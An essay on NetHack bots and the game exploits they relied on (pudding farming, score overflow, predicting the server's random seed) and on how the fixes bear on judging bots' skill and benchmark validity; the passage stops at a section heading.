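# Exploits in NetHack bots: random-number manipulation, monster farming and what their removal showed

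## NetHack, its bots and the terms used here

NetHack is a single-player computer game from 1987 in which a hero goes down through a randomly generated dungeon to fetch the Amulet of Yendor. Volunteers still develop it, and it is known as one of the hardest video games to win. For years programmers have tried to write bots (programs that play without a human) that could win it. The two best-known successes, BotHack in 2015 and SWAGGINZZZ in 2019, relied on weaknesses in the game. BotHack bred and killed monsters that divide when struck, and SWAGGINZZZ worked out the random numbers that decide the game's chance events. The developers later blocked both methods. The episode is small and unusually well documented, and it bears on the general question of how far a program's success shows its ability when part of that success came from a flaw in the test.

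### The game

The player sees the dungeon as a grid of text characters, with an @ for the hero, letters for most monsters and punctuation marks for objects and furniture. Time moves only when the player acts. The program builds a new dungeon for every game, so players can't memorise a route. Much of what happens is also random, including how much damage a blow does and what a room contains.

Players can learn how things in the game behave, and there is a lot to learn. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced a research interface to the game, counts more than 450 items and 580 types of monster. It gives the crossing to Medusa's island as an example of how they interact. Water rusts metal armour and wipes scrolls blank. A can of grease will waterproof a bag, and greased armour slips out of the grip of a kraken, which would otherwise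 drown the hero. But a cursed can greases the hero's hands instead, so the weapon falls. A towel can wipe off the grease, and it can also cover the hero's eyes against Medusa's gaze, which kills anyone who meets it.

Death is permanent. A player can save a game to resume it later, but not to go back and try again, and a single careless step can end a game of many hours. To win, the hero must descend around 50 levels, complete a quest, gather several special items and take the Amulet from the bottom of the dungeon. The hero then carries it back up, crosses the four Elemental Planes and offers it to their own god on the Astral Plane. The god makes the hero a demigod, so players call a win an ascension.

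A later revision of *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that only about 0.96% of games played in January 2024 on nethack.alt.org (NAO), the main public NetHack server, ended in ascension. This figure counts games rather than players, and many games on a public server are short and half-hearted. For *Dungeons and Data*, Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) collected 1.5 million NAO games that 48,454 people played between 2009 and 2020. The median score was 836 points, and the community considers anything under 2,000 a beginner's score.

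The best players win far more often. According to the NetHack Wiki's *Notable players*, a player called Tariru won 61 games in a row. Tariru may have picked favourable characters, but a player with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning each game would not win 61 in a row. Someone who knows the game well enough can win nearly every time, so luck is not what stops most people. A bot could in principle win that often without exploits.

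### Score and victory

The program also keeps a score. According to the player-maintained NetHack Wiki, each kill earns four times the monster's experience value, and identifying a potion or scroll by using it earns 10 points. When the game ends, the program adds roughly a point for each gold piece gained, 50 points for each level below the first, and 1,000 points for each level beyond the twentieth, up to 10,000. Ascension usually doubles the total. A winner then gets extra points for gems, amulets and artifacts in the pack.

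A player can win with a very low score. If the deepest level is the 45th, depth alone brings 44 × 50 = 2,200 points plus the capped 10,000. The total of 12,200 is the lowest winning score the wiki lists for the 3.6 versions. To get it, the player has to avoid the doubling by changing the hero's alignment before the offering. In version 3.4.3 the minimum was 24,400, and a player called Yeti scored exactly that in a 2014 tournament. Players tend to admire these wins more than high-scoring ones.

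A player called Berry ascended with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points, the largest number that a signed 64-bit variable can hold. Berry used a bug that produced too much gold when a statue containing gold came to life. In a 2003 tournament, a player called eit_brad repeatedly pasted the same list of commands into the game until the score overflowed the 32-bit variable that then held it.

The manual page that Arch Linux distributes with NetHack distinguishes winning from "merely playing to beat other people's high scores". The community has also built a ranking that ignores in-game points, the NetHack Wiki's *Z-score*, because score "is not a reliable measure of ability". It gives a player one point for the first ascension in a role (wizard, priest, samurai and so on), half a point for the second in that role and a third of a point for the third.

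Küttler and colleagues knew all this and still recommended score for comparing AI programs, because they thought wins were out of reach for the foreseeable future. They argued that score rises with depth, kills, gold and knowledge of items, all of which a program needs to win, though they doubted that maximising score would be enough to solve the game. Their argument seems right for weak players, since a program that survives longer will nearly always score more. It is much less convincing once a player has found a safe, unlimited source of points.

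### The first bots

The earliest known bot is Tim Newsome's *Bottie*. Later bot-writers keep a copy of its Python code, with a one-line description and no account of how it performed.

Eidolos acknowledged the limits of *nhbot*, a program written in Perl. The program ate when hungry, prayed when weak with hunger and fought whatever attacked it. It did not explore systematically or use stairs, so it could not go after the Amulet.

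Eidolos (Shawn Moore) later did much of the work on TAEB, the Tactical Amulet Extraction Bot, a far more ambitious project. TAEB was a framework that handled communication with NetHack and left the decisions to a replaceable module. On each step, a terminal emulator turned the incoming characters into a screen. One component parsed the English messages and dealt with menus and prompts. Another identified what was in each map cell from its symbol and colour. TAEB then called the decision module and translated the chosen action into keystrokes.

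Even reading the screen was hard. If the lower half of an update arrived a few milliseconds late, TAEB treated the blank area as solid rock and corrupted its own map. The developers worked around this by making TAEB follow every command with a network request that the server was bound to refuse. The refusal arrived with the game's response or just before it, so TAEB could use it to estimate when to read the screen.

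*Planar* (Smith, 2009) describes one of the decision modules, which Alex Smith wrote with Stefan O'Rear. The module treated hit points, food and gold as resources whose relative values changed as the hero grew hurt or hungry. It treated monsters as threats and estimated the harm each could do. It then searched for the chain of plans that would reach its goal with the least loss, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. In one of Smith's examples, the hero is hungry and a corpse lies nearby, with a golem on one side and a thieving nymph on the other. Planar's plan was to kill the golem first and then eat.

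Planar's best game reached the end of the second level of Sokoban, a side branch of boulder puzzles near the top of the dungeon. The hero then walked over a cockatrice corpse while blind and without gloves. Touching the corpse turned the hero to stone, and the bot had no code for this danger. The game ended with 34,179 points, about 10,000 more than Yeti later scored for a complete win.

Some of the same people wrote Saiph, mostly in C++ (Wahlberg, O'Rear and colleagues, *saiph*). It kept a map of labelled tiles and took further information from the game's messages, though pits were the only traps it recognised that way. Its developers noted in their list of things to fix that it sometimes picked up corpses for no clear reason, and that it could go up and down the same staircase repeatedly once it had run out of places to explore.

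None of these programs won. The first bot to ascend was based on BotHack, and the NetHack Wiki's *Bot* page dates its win to 25 January 2015.

### Public servers and versions

TAEB's developers chose not to build the bot into NetHack itself, although doing so would have ended the trouble with late screens. Code inside the game can change how the game behaves or pick up information that a player should not have. The developers also wanted to enter tournaments on public servers, where a bot has to play through the same text screen as everyone else.

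A public server runs the game on its own machine, and players connect over the network. NAO has been running since 2001 and is by far the most popular public server, according to the NetHack Wiki's *nethack.alt.org*. On NAO's home page, *Public NetHack server*, the administrators promise to record every game and let anyone watch it live. A win at home proves much less, because the player may have edited the source code to make the game easier or played in "explore mode", in which the hero cannot die. TAEB's developers said in 2009 that players value a server win more highly for these reasons, since only the administrators can change the code on a server. That code may still have flaws that a player can exploit from outside.

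NetHack's flaws differ by version. The official developers, the DevTeam, published nothing between 3.4.3 and 3.6.0, a gap they put at more than ten years when they announced 3.6.0. *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace* (Raymond and Stephenson, 2015), the handbook for that version, is dated 7 December. A weakness in 3.4.3 could therefore remain in the official game for all that time. Server administrators could fix bugs sooner, and NAO ran its own copy of 3.4.3 with a number of them already repaired. The latest major version, released on 2 May 2026, descends directly from 3.6 despite the jump in its number (NetHack DevTeam, 2026). NAO offered it the next day.

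| Version | Release | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4.3 | December 2003 | Official version when BotHack won |
| 3.6.0 | December 2015 | First official release after that win |
| 3.6.1 | 2018 | Official version when SWAGGINZZZ won |
| 3.6.2 | May 2019 | First official release after that win |
| 3.6.6 | March 2020 | Version inside the NetHack Learning Environment |
| 5.0.0 | May 2026 | Start of the present series |

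### Exploits, gaming and validity

An exploit uses the game, its program or its scoring to succeed in a way the designers did not intend. It is not necessarily cheating. Berry's use of statues broke no rule of the game, and eit_brad typed only input that the game accepted.

Specification gaming is meeting a stated goal or measure while missing what its designer wanted. For example, a town that wants fewer rats pays a bounty for each dead one, and some residents start breeding rats to collect it, which leaves the town worse off. Whether something counts as specification gaming depends on what the person who set the goal wanted. A bot that wins NetHack through an exploit is gaming the specification if somebody set the win as a test of skill, but not if its programmer wanted a win by any means.

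Benchmark validity is the degree to which a test score supports the claim about ability that people draw from it. If a driving examiner always uses the same few streets, a learner can pass by practising only those streets. The pass is good evidence that the learner can drive that route, but poor evidence that they can drive across an unfamiliar city. The learner may not know that the route never changes, so a benchmark can lose its validity without any specification gaming.

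An exploit in NetHack takes advantage of the game's rules, the program that runs them, or the measure of success.

Farming monsters that divide when struck exploits the game's rules. Each blow and each kill works as the developers intended, but because the monsters keep multiplying, a player can collect the rewards for killing them endlessly. This kind of exploit can only be removed by changing the rules, which affects every player, including those who never used it.

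Berry's gold came from a bug in the program, which miscalculated the amount when a hero woke a statue. No rule of NetHack grants extra gold for this. Predictable random numbers are also a fault in the program. The rules require dice rolls, which the program imitates with a calculation, so a player who can repeat the calculation plays under the same rules but without the chance. An administrator can fix this sort of fault on a single server without honest players noticing any difference.

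The commands that eit_brad pasted exploited the tournament's scoring. The tournament had a prize for points, and the game gave points for actions that a player could repeat. A contest that counted only ascensions would not have rewarded the repetition, so whoever keeps the ranking can fix the problem without changing the game.

One feat can draw on more than one of these. Berry got the gold through a fault in the program and set a record with it because the scoring formula counts gold. Repairing the statues prevents others from repeating Berry's feat, but not eit_brad's, which did not rely on a bug.

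## BotHack and pudding farming, 2014–2015

BotHack won with the help of pudding farming, a trick that human players had known for more than twenty years. A black pudding is a slow, mindless blob that divides in two when the hero hits it with iron. In NetHack 3.4.3, a player could keep splitting puddings to maintain a supply, and kill the surplus for the items they left behind. This takes a lot of repetition and little judgement, so it suits a program better than a person.

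### How a pudding farm worked

A farmer first needs a pudding. Puddings rarely appear by chance, but kicking a sink may produce one, once per sink, according to NetHackWiki's *Black pudding*. The farmer also needs a weak weapon, because a strong one kills puddings faster than they can divide. NetHackWiki's *Pudding farming* describes the usual choice, an iron dagger or knife that the player has blunted by engraving on the floor. The puddings' acid then corrodes it until each hit removes exactly one hit point, the unit of a creature's health. Players often name such a weapon "Puddingbane".

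A pudding divides if an iron weapon hits it and leaves it with more than one hit point. In NetHack 3.6.1, the routine that makes the copy splits the current hit points between the two puddings, but both keep the original's maximum (NetHackWiki, *Source:NetHack 3.6.1/src/makemon.c*). Players described the same behaviour on NetHackWiki's *Talk:Pudding farming* in 2011, when 3.4.3 was still the official version. They noted that this lets the halves eventually heal to full strength and divide again.

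Suppose a pudding has 40 hit points and the weapon does one point of damage. The first hit leaves 39, and the pudding divides into one with 20 and one with 19. If the player keeps hitting the pieces, 15 hits produce 16 puddings, each with one or two hit points and too weak to divide further. Division doesn't lower a pudding's maximum hit points, so all 16 can heal to 40. If the player waits long enough for them to heal, they can be divided in the same way to make 256.

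Once NetHack has created a certain number of a species, it marks the species as extinct and stops creating more at random. Puddings created by division did not count towards this limit, so a herd could grow far past it. Farmers only had to avoid making puddings extinct in some other way, because an extinct species cannot divide.

Most farmers wanted to face one pudding at a time. The Shrewd Dude (2006), in *How to Raise the Perfect Pudding*, drew a ring of boulders around an altar, with room for the hero and the pudding under attack. In a reply, Cyde Weys suggested killing the puddings on the altar, so that the player could sacrifice the corpses where they fell. Farmers also liked to stand on a square where they had engraved "Elbereth", a word that scares most monsters out of attacking hand to hand.

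### The odds of a useful item

Every black pudding that the player killed left a corpse, and some also left an unrelated item, which players call a death drop. According to NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/mon.c*, the program has a one-in-six chance of creating a random object where the monster died, and it checks separately whether to leave a corpse. The same rules apply to cloned puddings, so each clone was as likely to leave an item as the original.

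Black puddings were better to farm than brown puddings, which divide in the same way. When a monster smaller than a human dies, the program deletes most drops that weigh more than three units. Brown puddings are small and an amulet weighs 20 units, so a brown pudding can never leave an amulet as a death drop.

An amulet of life saving shows what the odds meant in practice. It brings its wearer back from death once. NetHackWiki's *Amulet* puts amulets at 1% of random items in the main dungeon, and life saving at 7.5% of amulets. The chance that a kill leaves one is therefore

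1/6 × 1/100 × 7.5/100 = 1/8,000.

In the main dungeon, a farmer has to kill 8,000 puddings on average to get one amulet of life saving. In Gehennom, the underworld below it, 4% of random items are amulets, so the average falls to 2,000. After 8,000 kills in the main dungeon, a farmer has about a 63% chance of having found at least one amulet of life saving, and the chance reaches 95% after about 24,000 kills. The wiki's percentages are for the present version of the game, so the odds in 3.4.3 may have been slightly different.

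The same 8,000 kills also leave more than 1,300 other items, some of which grant wishes. NetHackWiki's *Expert pudding farming* says farmers can expect plenty of smoky potions and magic lamps, either of which may release a genie that grants a wish, and perhaps a few wands of wishing. A player can wish for an amulet of life saving, so getting one probably took well under 8,000 kills.

Eating the corpses could also make the hero resistant to cold, electric shock and poison, and sacrificing them could earn a powerful weapon from the hero's god. A black pudding has a base experience value of 221, so each kill was worth about 4 × 221 = 884 points. After 28 kills, a farmer had gained more points than Yeti scored for an entire win.

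### Scripts and the score that overflowed

Pudding farming dates back to at least 1993, when someone wrote a post, linked from NetHackWiki, about farming brown puddings. Doing it by hand was slow, but players later realised that a terminal treats pasted text as typed input, so they could paste in a long list of commands and let the game run through it.

In the 2003 /dev/null tournament, an annual November contest, eit_brad overflowed the score by repeating commands. The largest score the game could then store was 2,147,483,647. Adding one more point usually wraps the number round to −2,147,483,648, because one of the variable's 32 bits records whether the number is negative. Reaching the maximum from zero would take about 2.4 million black puddings at 884 points each. The NetHack Wiki does not record which commands eit_brad repeated, so the overflow may not have involved puddings.

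The organisers took it in good humour. In their 1 December 2003 news post on /dev/null/network's *Welcome to /dev/null/nethack*, they congratulated eit_brad for forcing "a full re-think of what a NetHack Tournament trophy should be for".

Other players also reached the maximum score. NetHackWiki's *Integer overflow* lists an NAO game from October 2006 that ended with −2,147,474,899 points. If the score wrapped round once, the player had exceeded the maximum by only 8,750. In Haakon Studebaker's thread *highest scoring nethack game*, a player called james declared that "score is broken" because several games had ended on exactly the maximum. The challenge, james explained, was now to finish on that exact number. Because ascending doubled the score, a player who meant to ascend had to stop at just under half the maximum, and james thought it was easier to hit the target by dying.

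NAO later moved to a 64-bit version of the program, which raised the limit far beyond what any farm could reach. The developers also added a check against wrapping to the official code. The check relies on overflow, which C leaves undefined, so it may not work with every compiler.

Some players went further than pasting and wrote programs to run the farm. *Nethack farming bot* (Boender, 2005) reported on one by Benjamin Schieder, which ate when the hero was hungry, sacrificed the corpses and prayed. It also cleared scrolls of scare monster off the altar, and it stopped if the hero was turning to stone, growing weak or dying. It was a bot in a narrow sense, since a person had to play the game until the farm was running.

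Demand for this sort of help was strong. Jove (2005), in *YANI*, proposed a simple language for automating NetHack and predicted that players would clamor for certain features, including pudding farming.

Pasting was the riskier method, because a pasted list of commands keeps running whatever happens to the hero. To address this, the guide to expert farming used an option on NAO that stops the input when a chosen message appears. Its list of dangerous messages is dozens of lines long and includes warnings of strangling eels, the onset of petrification, hunger and confusion. The guide also advised farmers to save often, because long sessions had corrupted games on the server. Berry, who later contributed advice to the wiki's discussion page, mentioned pastes of 1,000 turns and warned that mistakes in setting them up led to "really stupid deaths".

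### Was it cheating?

Players never agreed on whether pudding farming was legitimate. Critics complained that it made the rarest items in the game common, since players could collect as many amulets of life saving as they had patience for. Defenders replied that no rule forbade it. The Shrewd Dude made fun of the dispute by telling readers that a model citizen waits for a weakened pudding to heal, while anyone who kills it is a "filthy pudding farmer".

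Jove, replying to the same guide, thought the DevTeam had already set a savage punishment for pudding farming, which was having to do it. According to Jove, nobody farmed puddings more than once for the sake of a win unless they enjoyed it. The signature under the message read, "I take what I'm given. You exploit the game. He's an abusive cheater."

Farming also had a practical defence. In *Pudding farming?* (NeoUltima, 2005), a thread asking how farming worked, one player answered that the hero should be "quite tough" before trying it. Another added that a hero who could farm safely was probably ready to head for the end of the game anyway. On this view, farming did not help weak players win, because they could not run a farm.

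NetHackWiki's *Cheating* now lists farming among "dubious actions" and notes that even extreme farming does not guarantee a win. It classes exploiting a bug as probably cheating and abusing the random number generator as definitely cheating. This ranking seems reasonable, because a pudding farmer uses only rules that every player can see at work.

Jove's argument from boredom works well for people but not for bots. Tedium put most people off farming, which may explain why the DevTeam could leave it alone for so long. A bot can kill 8,000 puddings as readily as eight and collect the full reward.

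### BotHack's design

krajj7, in *BotHack*, presents the project as a framework for NetHack bots. It is written in Clojure, a language that runs on the Java platform. Like TAEB, it kept the reading of the game apart from the decisions, and it could play on public servers. krajj7 took the data on monsters from Saiph and much of the data on items from TAEB. BotHack could therefore start with a good deal of knowledge that earlier bot-writers had already put into usable form.

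The bot moved around using A*, a standard search method that finds a short route by trying the most promising directions first. When a map symbol could stand for more than one monster, the framework used the game's "look" command to identify the monster.

Identifying items took more work because NetHack shuffles the appearance of many of them in each new game. A spherical amulet may save the hero's life in one game and strangle the hero in the next. BotHack recorded clues such as the price a shopkeeper asked, or what happened when the hero engraved with an unknown wand. It then ruled out every type of item that did not fit the clues, using logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows.

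Much of the rest was code for particular places. The bot had a solver for all the Sokoban puzzles, and the framework included the fixed traps and secret doors of the demons' lairs. A player who signed as John H. had already listed the castle, the Wizard's Tower and several other awkward places in Jove's 2005 thread, and concluded that a bot-writer would probably do best to handle each one as a special case.

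### From the first level to the first win

krajj7 kept a dated log of the bot's progress. In April 2014, a first trivial bot ran blindly around the top level until the hero starved. By June a better one could get several levels down, where it usually died because it had no combat tactics.

On 23 October 2014 the bot completed the whole game in wizard mode, NetHack's debugging mode, which krajj7 used to give the hero overpowered equipment at the start. The bot then gathered the special items, took the Amulet and made the offering on its own, in an hour and 42 minutes of real time. The run didn't count as a win, but it showed that the bot could already find its way through the whole game if the hero was strong enough to survive.

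In ordinary games, the bot had to find its own equipment. In November krajj7 described an opening strategy in which the bot took armour from dwarves and dipped a long sword in a fountain to turn it into Excalibur, a magical sword. The bot stayed alive by "fighting cautiously and abusing Elbereth".

By 27 December, BotHack was reaching the castle "fairly regularly". The castle is at the bottom of the main dungeon and has no stairs down, so the hero has to leave by a trap door to the Valley of the Dead. According to NetHackWiki's *NetHack 3.6.0*, the hero then descends through Gehennom to a spot where a ritual opens the way to the last level. In its best game up to then, the bot had finished the quest and cleared many levels of Gehennom, including the tower of Vlad, who holds one of the items for the ritual. The demon lord Orcus then summoned Demogorgon, a more dangerous demon, which killed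 the hero. krajj7 called BotHack the most successful NetHack bot so far, and it had done all this without a farm.

In the entry for 25 January 2015, krajj7 reported adding pudding farming and wrote that the bot had "finally managed to win the game without wizmode cheating". On 22 June, krajj7 recorded two more wins, by slightly modified versions of the bot playing a Samurai and a Knight in Junethack, an annual tournament.

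### How much of the win came from farming

The order of events suggests that farming mattered a lot. The bot had shown in October that it could finish the game with a strong enough hero, but in December it still could not make its own hero strong enough. A farm supplies that missing strength through better equipment and, with luck, some wishes and an amulet or two of life saving, each of which prevents one death. These help a bot survive bad decisions without improving its judgement.

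Still, the log is weak evidence for how large the effect was. krajj7 does not record where the bot farmed, how long it spent there, what it collected, or how many games it lost before the win. This matters because a bot good enough to die deep in Gehennom will sometimes get further than usual over many attempts. A month of other improvements to the code may also have helped, and krajj7 does not mention in the June entry whether the winning versions farmed.

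The fairest test would have been to run the January bot for a few hundred games with the farming code on and a few hundred with it off. Without a comparison like this, nobody can measure how much farming contributed.

Farming alone could not have been enough to win. Schieder's program had farmed puddings ten years earlier, but it did nothing else and so could not have won a game. Another bot, Demonia, illustrates how much else BotHack had to do. According to the NetHack Wiki, Demonia first reached the castle on 3 February 2015, nine days after BotHack's win. It wandered around the surrounding maze for thousands of turns because its programmer had written no code for getting inside, a problem that no amount of equipment would have solved.

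The advice that a farmer should be "quite tough" also applies to programs. BotHack had to survive the early game, find a pudding and handle the dangers of the farm before it gained anything. Without farming, it could probably have got deep into Gehennom but not come back out with the Amulet. Most of the skill it showed was in the code that krajj7 had finished by December.

### What version 3.6.0 changed

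NetHack 3.6.0 came out in December 2015, a little over ten months after the win. Players had been asking for a limit on farming since at least January 2006, so the DevTeam may not have acted because of BotHack. Ideas in a thread on the game's newsgroup that month included making puddings stronger as the player killed more of them, stopping clones from leaving corpses and items, and counting each division towards extinction.

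The DevTeam targeted the rewards of pudding farming. In NetHack 3.6.0, puddings began leaving globs instead of corpses. These lumps of pudding merge with any neighbouring glob. Players could not sacrifice them, and had little reason to eat them until 3.6.1 because a bug prevented globs from giving any resistances.

Farmed puddings also stopped leaving death drops. According to NetHackWiki's *Death drop*, which describes version 3.6.4, most monsters still have a one-in-six chance of leaving a random item, but monsters that leave no corpse never do, and neither do clones. Either rule alone would have ended the supply of items from a pudding farm. The rule about clones also covers gremlins, which multiply in water and had also been farmed by players.

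Finally, the DevTeam cut the points for killing cloned puddings, so farming them was no longer a good way to get a high score.

The programmers left the way puddings divide unchanged. In the 3.6.1 code, a clone still keeps the full maximum hit points, and the programmers note in a comment that other parts of the program may halve the maximum if necessary. A player could therefore still fill a level with puddings, but killing 8,000 clones would produce no amulets of life saving or other random items.

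The fix applied only to monsters that divide. Players could still farm for points in other ways. Thacker (2026), in *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, describes summoning and killing krakens to top NAO's NetHack 5.0 leaderboard.

### Other ways to stop a farm

Other programmers had published fixes for the problem before the DevTeam did. NetHack's code is open, so anyone can publish a variant (a modified version of the game) or a patch (a set of changes that others can apply to their own copy). Most of these fixes were milder than the official one.

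SLASH'EM, a large variant, removed death drops from all monsters without hands, including puddings. Players could still eat the corpses or sacrifice them, though the hero's god might send servants that killed the herd. UnNetHack also removed the drops, and it halved a pudding's maximum hit points each time it divided, so the herd could no longer grow without limit.

The NetHack Patch Database describes a patch with a setting called NO_FARMING, which makes puddings divide almost as gremlins do. A pudding's maximum hit points shrink with each division. Careful farming therefore turns one pudding into nearly as many two-point puddings as the original had hit points, and then the farming ends. A pudding with 40 hit points would yield fewer than 40 kills. At one item per six kills, that is six or seven items, with about a 0.5% chance that one is an amulet of life saving. The patch further reduces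 the number of items by deleting any that the pudding would have corroded or rotted.

Farmers could also kill a pudding, keep the corpse and later revive it with a wand of undead turning. The patch's NO_FARMING setting prevents this. A companion setting, NO_CAMPING, makes the gods tire of repeated sacrifices of the same kind of corpse.

NetHack 4, another variant, left farming unrestricted but added pudding-splitting to the game's "conducts", the voluntary restrictions that NetHack tracks, such as never eating meat or never praying. Anyone looking at a finished game could then see whether the player had split puddings.

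| Version or patch | Can one pudding supply a farm forever? | What a farmer loses |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack 3.4.3 | Yes | Nothing |
| SLASH'EM | Yes | Death drops |
| UnNetHack | No | Death drops and the endless herd |
| NO_FARMING patch | No | The endless herd and some death drops |
| NetHack 4 | Yes | The conduct of never splitting a pudding |
| NetHack 3.6.0 | Yes | Corpses, death drops and most of the points |

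NetHack 4's approach has an advantage for judging bots, because it leaves the game unchanged and separates wins with farming from wins without it, a comparison that BotHack's log lacks. But it does not help a tournament that counts every win alike. For such a tournament, the NO_FARMING patch looks like the best compromise, because a player who meets a pudding by accident keeps most of the normal reward and a farmer soon runs out of puddings.

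SLASH'EM shows how hard it is to remove every exploit. Players on the wiki's discussion page agreed that pudding farming no longer produced items there, but they suggested alternatives. These included farming gremlins, making the gremlins fight each other so that the survivors would regain hit points, farming the monsters that a throne can summon, and collecting wishes from the variant's fortune-telling gypsies.

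### Elbereth and the missing comparison

Version 3.6.0 also weakened the Elbereth engraving, which BotHack relied on. In 3.4.3, a hero who had burned the word Elbereth into the floor could stand on it and fight indefinitely, while most monsters would not attack hand to hand. Since 3.6.0, even a burned engraving disappears if the hero attacks with a weapon while standing on it. It may also disappear when it scares a monster away.

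The new Elbereth rule would have hurt BotHack well before it reached a farm, since krajj7 named Elbereth as one of the two things that kept the hero alive early in the game. It would also have made farming more dangerous, because the usual method was to stand on the engraving and attack the next square, and the first attack now removes the protection.

A failure by BotHack on 3.6.0 would therefore be hard to interpret. The bot might lose because it had no farm, or because its hero died on the fifth level without the old Elbereth, which it was programmed to use for protection. Separating the two causes would require restoring the old Elbereth in a copy of 3.6.0 and running the bot on both the modified and unmodified games. The bot would also have to be adapted to the new version's messages and items, and mistakes in that work would lower its results as well.

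krajj7's log records no such attempt. It ends in June 2015, six months before 3.6.0 came out, and krajj7 archived the project in May 2021. Later bots don't fill the gap, because programs such as AutoAscend, which played 3.6.6, used different code from the start.

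## Working out the random seed on a public server, 2009

Six years before BotHack's win, players on NAO had already learned to manipulate the server's random numbers. On 2 March 2009, the developers of the bot TAEB published *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* on their blog. The post explains several such attacks, and NetHackWiki's *Random number generator* names Sartak as the post's author. The attacks exploited a weakness in the program without changing NetHack's rules. Sartak and two other players, switch and Adeon, carried them out as demonstrations, partly by hand. Sartak tried them on NAO but "never for actual ascensions".

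### How a seeded generator works

NetHack gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a routine that starts from one number, the seed, and calculates all the others from it. The results look random, but anyone with the same routine and the same seed can calculate them too.

A toy random-number generator multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, divides by 16 and keeps the remainder as the next number. With a seed of 8, the first step gives 5 × 8 + 3 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 11. The next gives 5 × 11 + 3 = 58, which leaves 10. The full sequence is 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, and then it repeats.

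Dividing each number by 6, taking the remainder and adding 1 gives a roll of a six-sided die. The toy generator's rolls are 6, 5, 6, 1, 4, 3, 4, 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, 2, 1, 2, 3. NetHack also uses remainders to get numbers in the required range (NetHackWiki, *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/rnd.c*).

Suppose two players start separate games with the seed 8. If both attack with a weapon that rolls one die for damage, both do 6 points, and their games stay identical as long as they keep making the same moves. But suppose one of them opens with a spell that rolls two dice. The spell does 6 + 5 = 11 points and uses two random numbers instead of one. The next roll is then 6 for the spellcaster and 5 for the other player, so their games are no longer identical.

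### A seed from the clock

NetHack 3.4.3 took its seed from the computer's clock. The routine in NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/hacklib.c* passes the generator the number of seconds since the start of 1970. For example, a game that starts at 00:13:02 GMT on 13 November 2015 has the seed 1447373582 (dwangoAC, 2016, *Submission #5085*).

Seeding the random-number generator from the clock was ordinary programming practice. UNSW's *Sidetrack*, a lecture slide on random numbers, suggests using the clock to vary a program's output between runs. That is enough for someone at home who just wants a new dungeon each time, but not for a public server, where a player may have a reason to guess the seed.

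The seed was easy to guess. *SWAGGINZZZ*, which describes the 2019 bot, explains that the seed has 32 bits on Linux, which allows 4,294,967,296 values. But a player who knows to within a minute when a game began has only 121 seeds to try, one for each second. Even a year of starting times covers less than 1% of the possible seeds.

Sartak told readers they could check this by typing "nethack" in two terminal windows, pressing enter in both within the same second and choosing the same character. Both games should then start with the same map and the same attributes.

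### Choosing the second at which to start

Since the starting time determined the game, a player could look for a lucky game in advance. Sartak's method used a private copy of NetHack that accepted any starting time. The copy could create the game for 11:00:00, then the one for 11:00:01, and so on. After finding a good one, the player started a game on the server at the exact second that had produced it.

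Sartak generated thousands of first levels until one contained a wand of wishing. Each hour has 3,600 possible starting times, so searching several thousand covers only the next few hours. Players normally get this wand at the castle, and dwangoAC notes that its wishes are usually enough to win the game.

The hard part was starting the game on time, because the server's clock could differ from the player's by seconds or even minutes and the server did not display its time. Sartak's solution was to start a game on the server, note the time at home, and then generate local games for that second and the seconds around it until one had the same map and attributes. If the matching game was the one for seven seconds later, the server's clock was seven seconds ahead of the player's. The player still had to start the real game within the right second, which Sartak called the only point at which the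 method could fail.

The method worked three times in one day. On an account called WowDeath, Sartak found wands of wishing on the first level and, instead of using them to win, had the hero die from kicking them.

### The offline twin

A player who had missed the lucky second could still find the seed by the same matching process and use it to run a copy of the server game at home. The two games stayed identical as long as the player typed the same commands into both.

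The player could edit the home copy to show the whole map and the true identity of every item. To anyone watching on the server, the hero would seem to have x-ray vision. The player could also try a dangerous move in the home copy first and, if the hero died, do something else on the server.

Sartak learned of this from switch, who told Sartak to start a game and wait. Then switch said the gold in the upper right corner of the room was 70 pieces. Sartak had not looked at it yet, but switch had found the seed and looked at the same gold in another copy of the game.

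To keep the two copies of the game in sync, the home computer has to use the same random-number routine as the server, because NetHack 3.4.3 calls different ones on different operating systems. The date and time also matter, because the game checks the clock for the phase of the moon, midnight and Friday the 13th, all of which affect play. dwangoAC, whose team scripted an entire game in advance, mentions that running the script on a full moon by mistake could put it out of sync.

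A twin would also undermine TAEB's reason for staying outside the game's code. A bot running a twin on its own machine could play through the server's text screen and still know what was in every potion.

### Finding the seed by observation

An NAO administrator called paxed changed the server's copy of NetHack to take its seed from the operating system's random source, which draws on unpredictable data such as the timing of keystrokes. Players could no longer guess the seed from the time a game had started. But there were still only about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and Adeon showed that a player could find the right one by watching the game's random events.

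The toy generator shows why this is possible. Suppose a player doesn't know where the generator is in its sequence and sees a roll of 4. The sequence has a 4 in three places. If the next roll is a 3, only two of those places are still possible, and if the roll after that is a 2, only one is. The player then knows the next six rolls will be 5, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 6.

Keeping count of the random numbers NetHack has used is hard because monster movement and other hidden events use up some every turn, and the player can't see how many. Adeon needed an action that used a known number of them, showed the result on the screen and did not let a turn pass. Sartak describes the action only as "something similar to the artifact naming exploit".

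Artifacts are unique named items, such as Excalibur, and the game stops players from giving their names to ordinary items of the same type. If a player tries to name an ordinary long sword "Excalibur", the hero's hand slips and one letter comes out wrong. According to NetHackWiki's *Naming artifacts*, players used this to identify items. For example, naming a helmet "The Mitre of Holiness" failed only if it was a helm of brilliance. The DevTeam prevented this in NetHack 3.6.0 by making the hand slip for any unidentified item in the right category.

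The slip also reveals random numbers. NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.2.0/do name.c* reproduces the code for an earlier version, in which one random number determines the position of the wrong letter and another determines its replacement. The replacement is a letter from a to y, and the program picks again if it gets the original letter. The player sees the result immediately, and no turn passes.

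"Excalibur" has nine letters, and each can change into 24 others, so a slip has 9 × 24 = 216 possible results. Five slips have 216⁵, or about 470 billion, possible combinations, more than a hundred times the 4.3 billion possible seeds, so five misspelt names would usually be enough to identify the seed. A desktop computer could check every seed, and Adeon had written code that worked out a server game's seed from such observations.

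### Discarding numbers until a wish comes up

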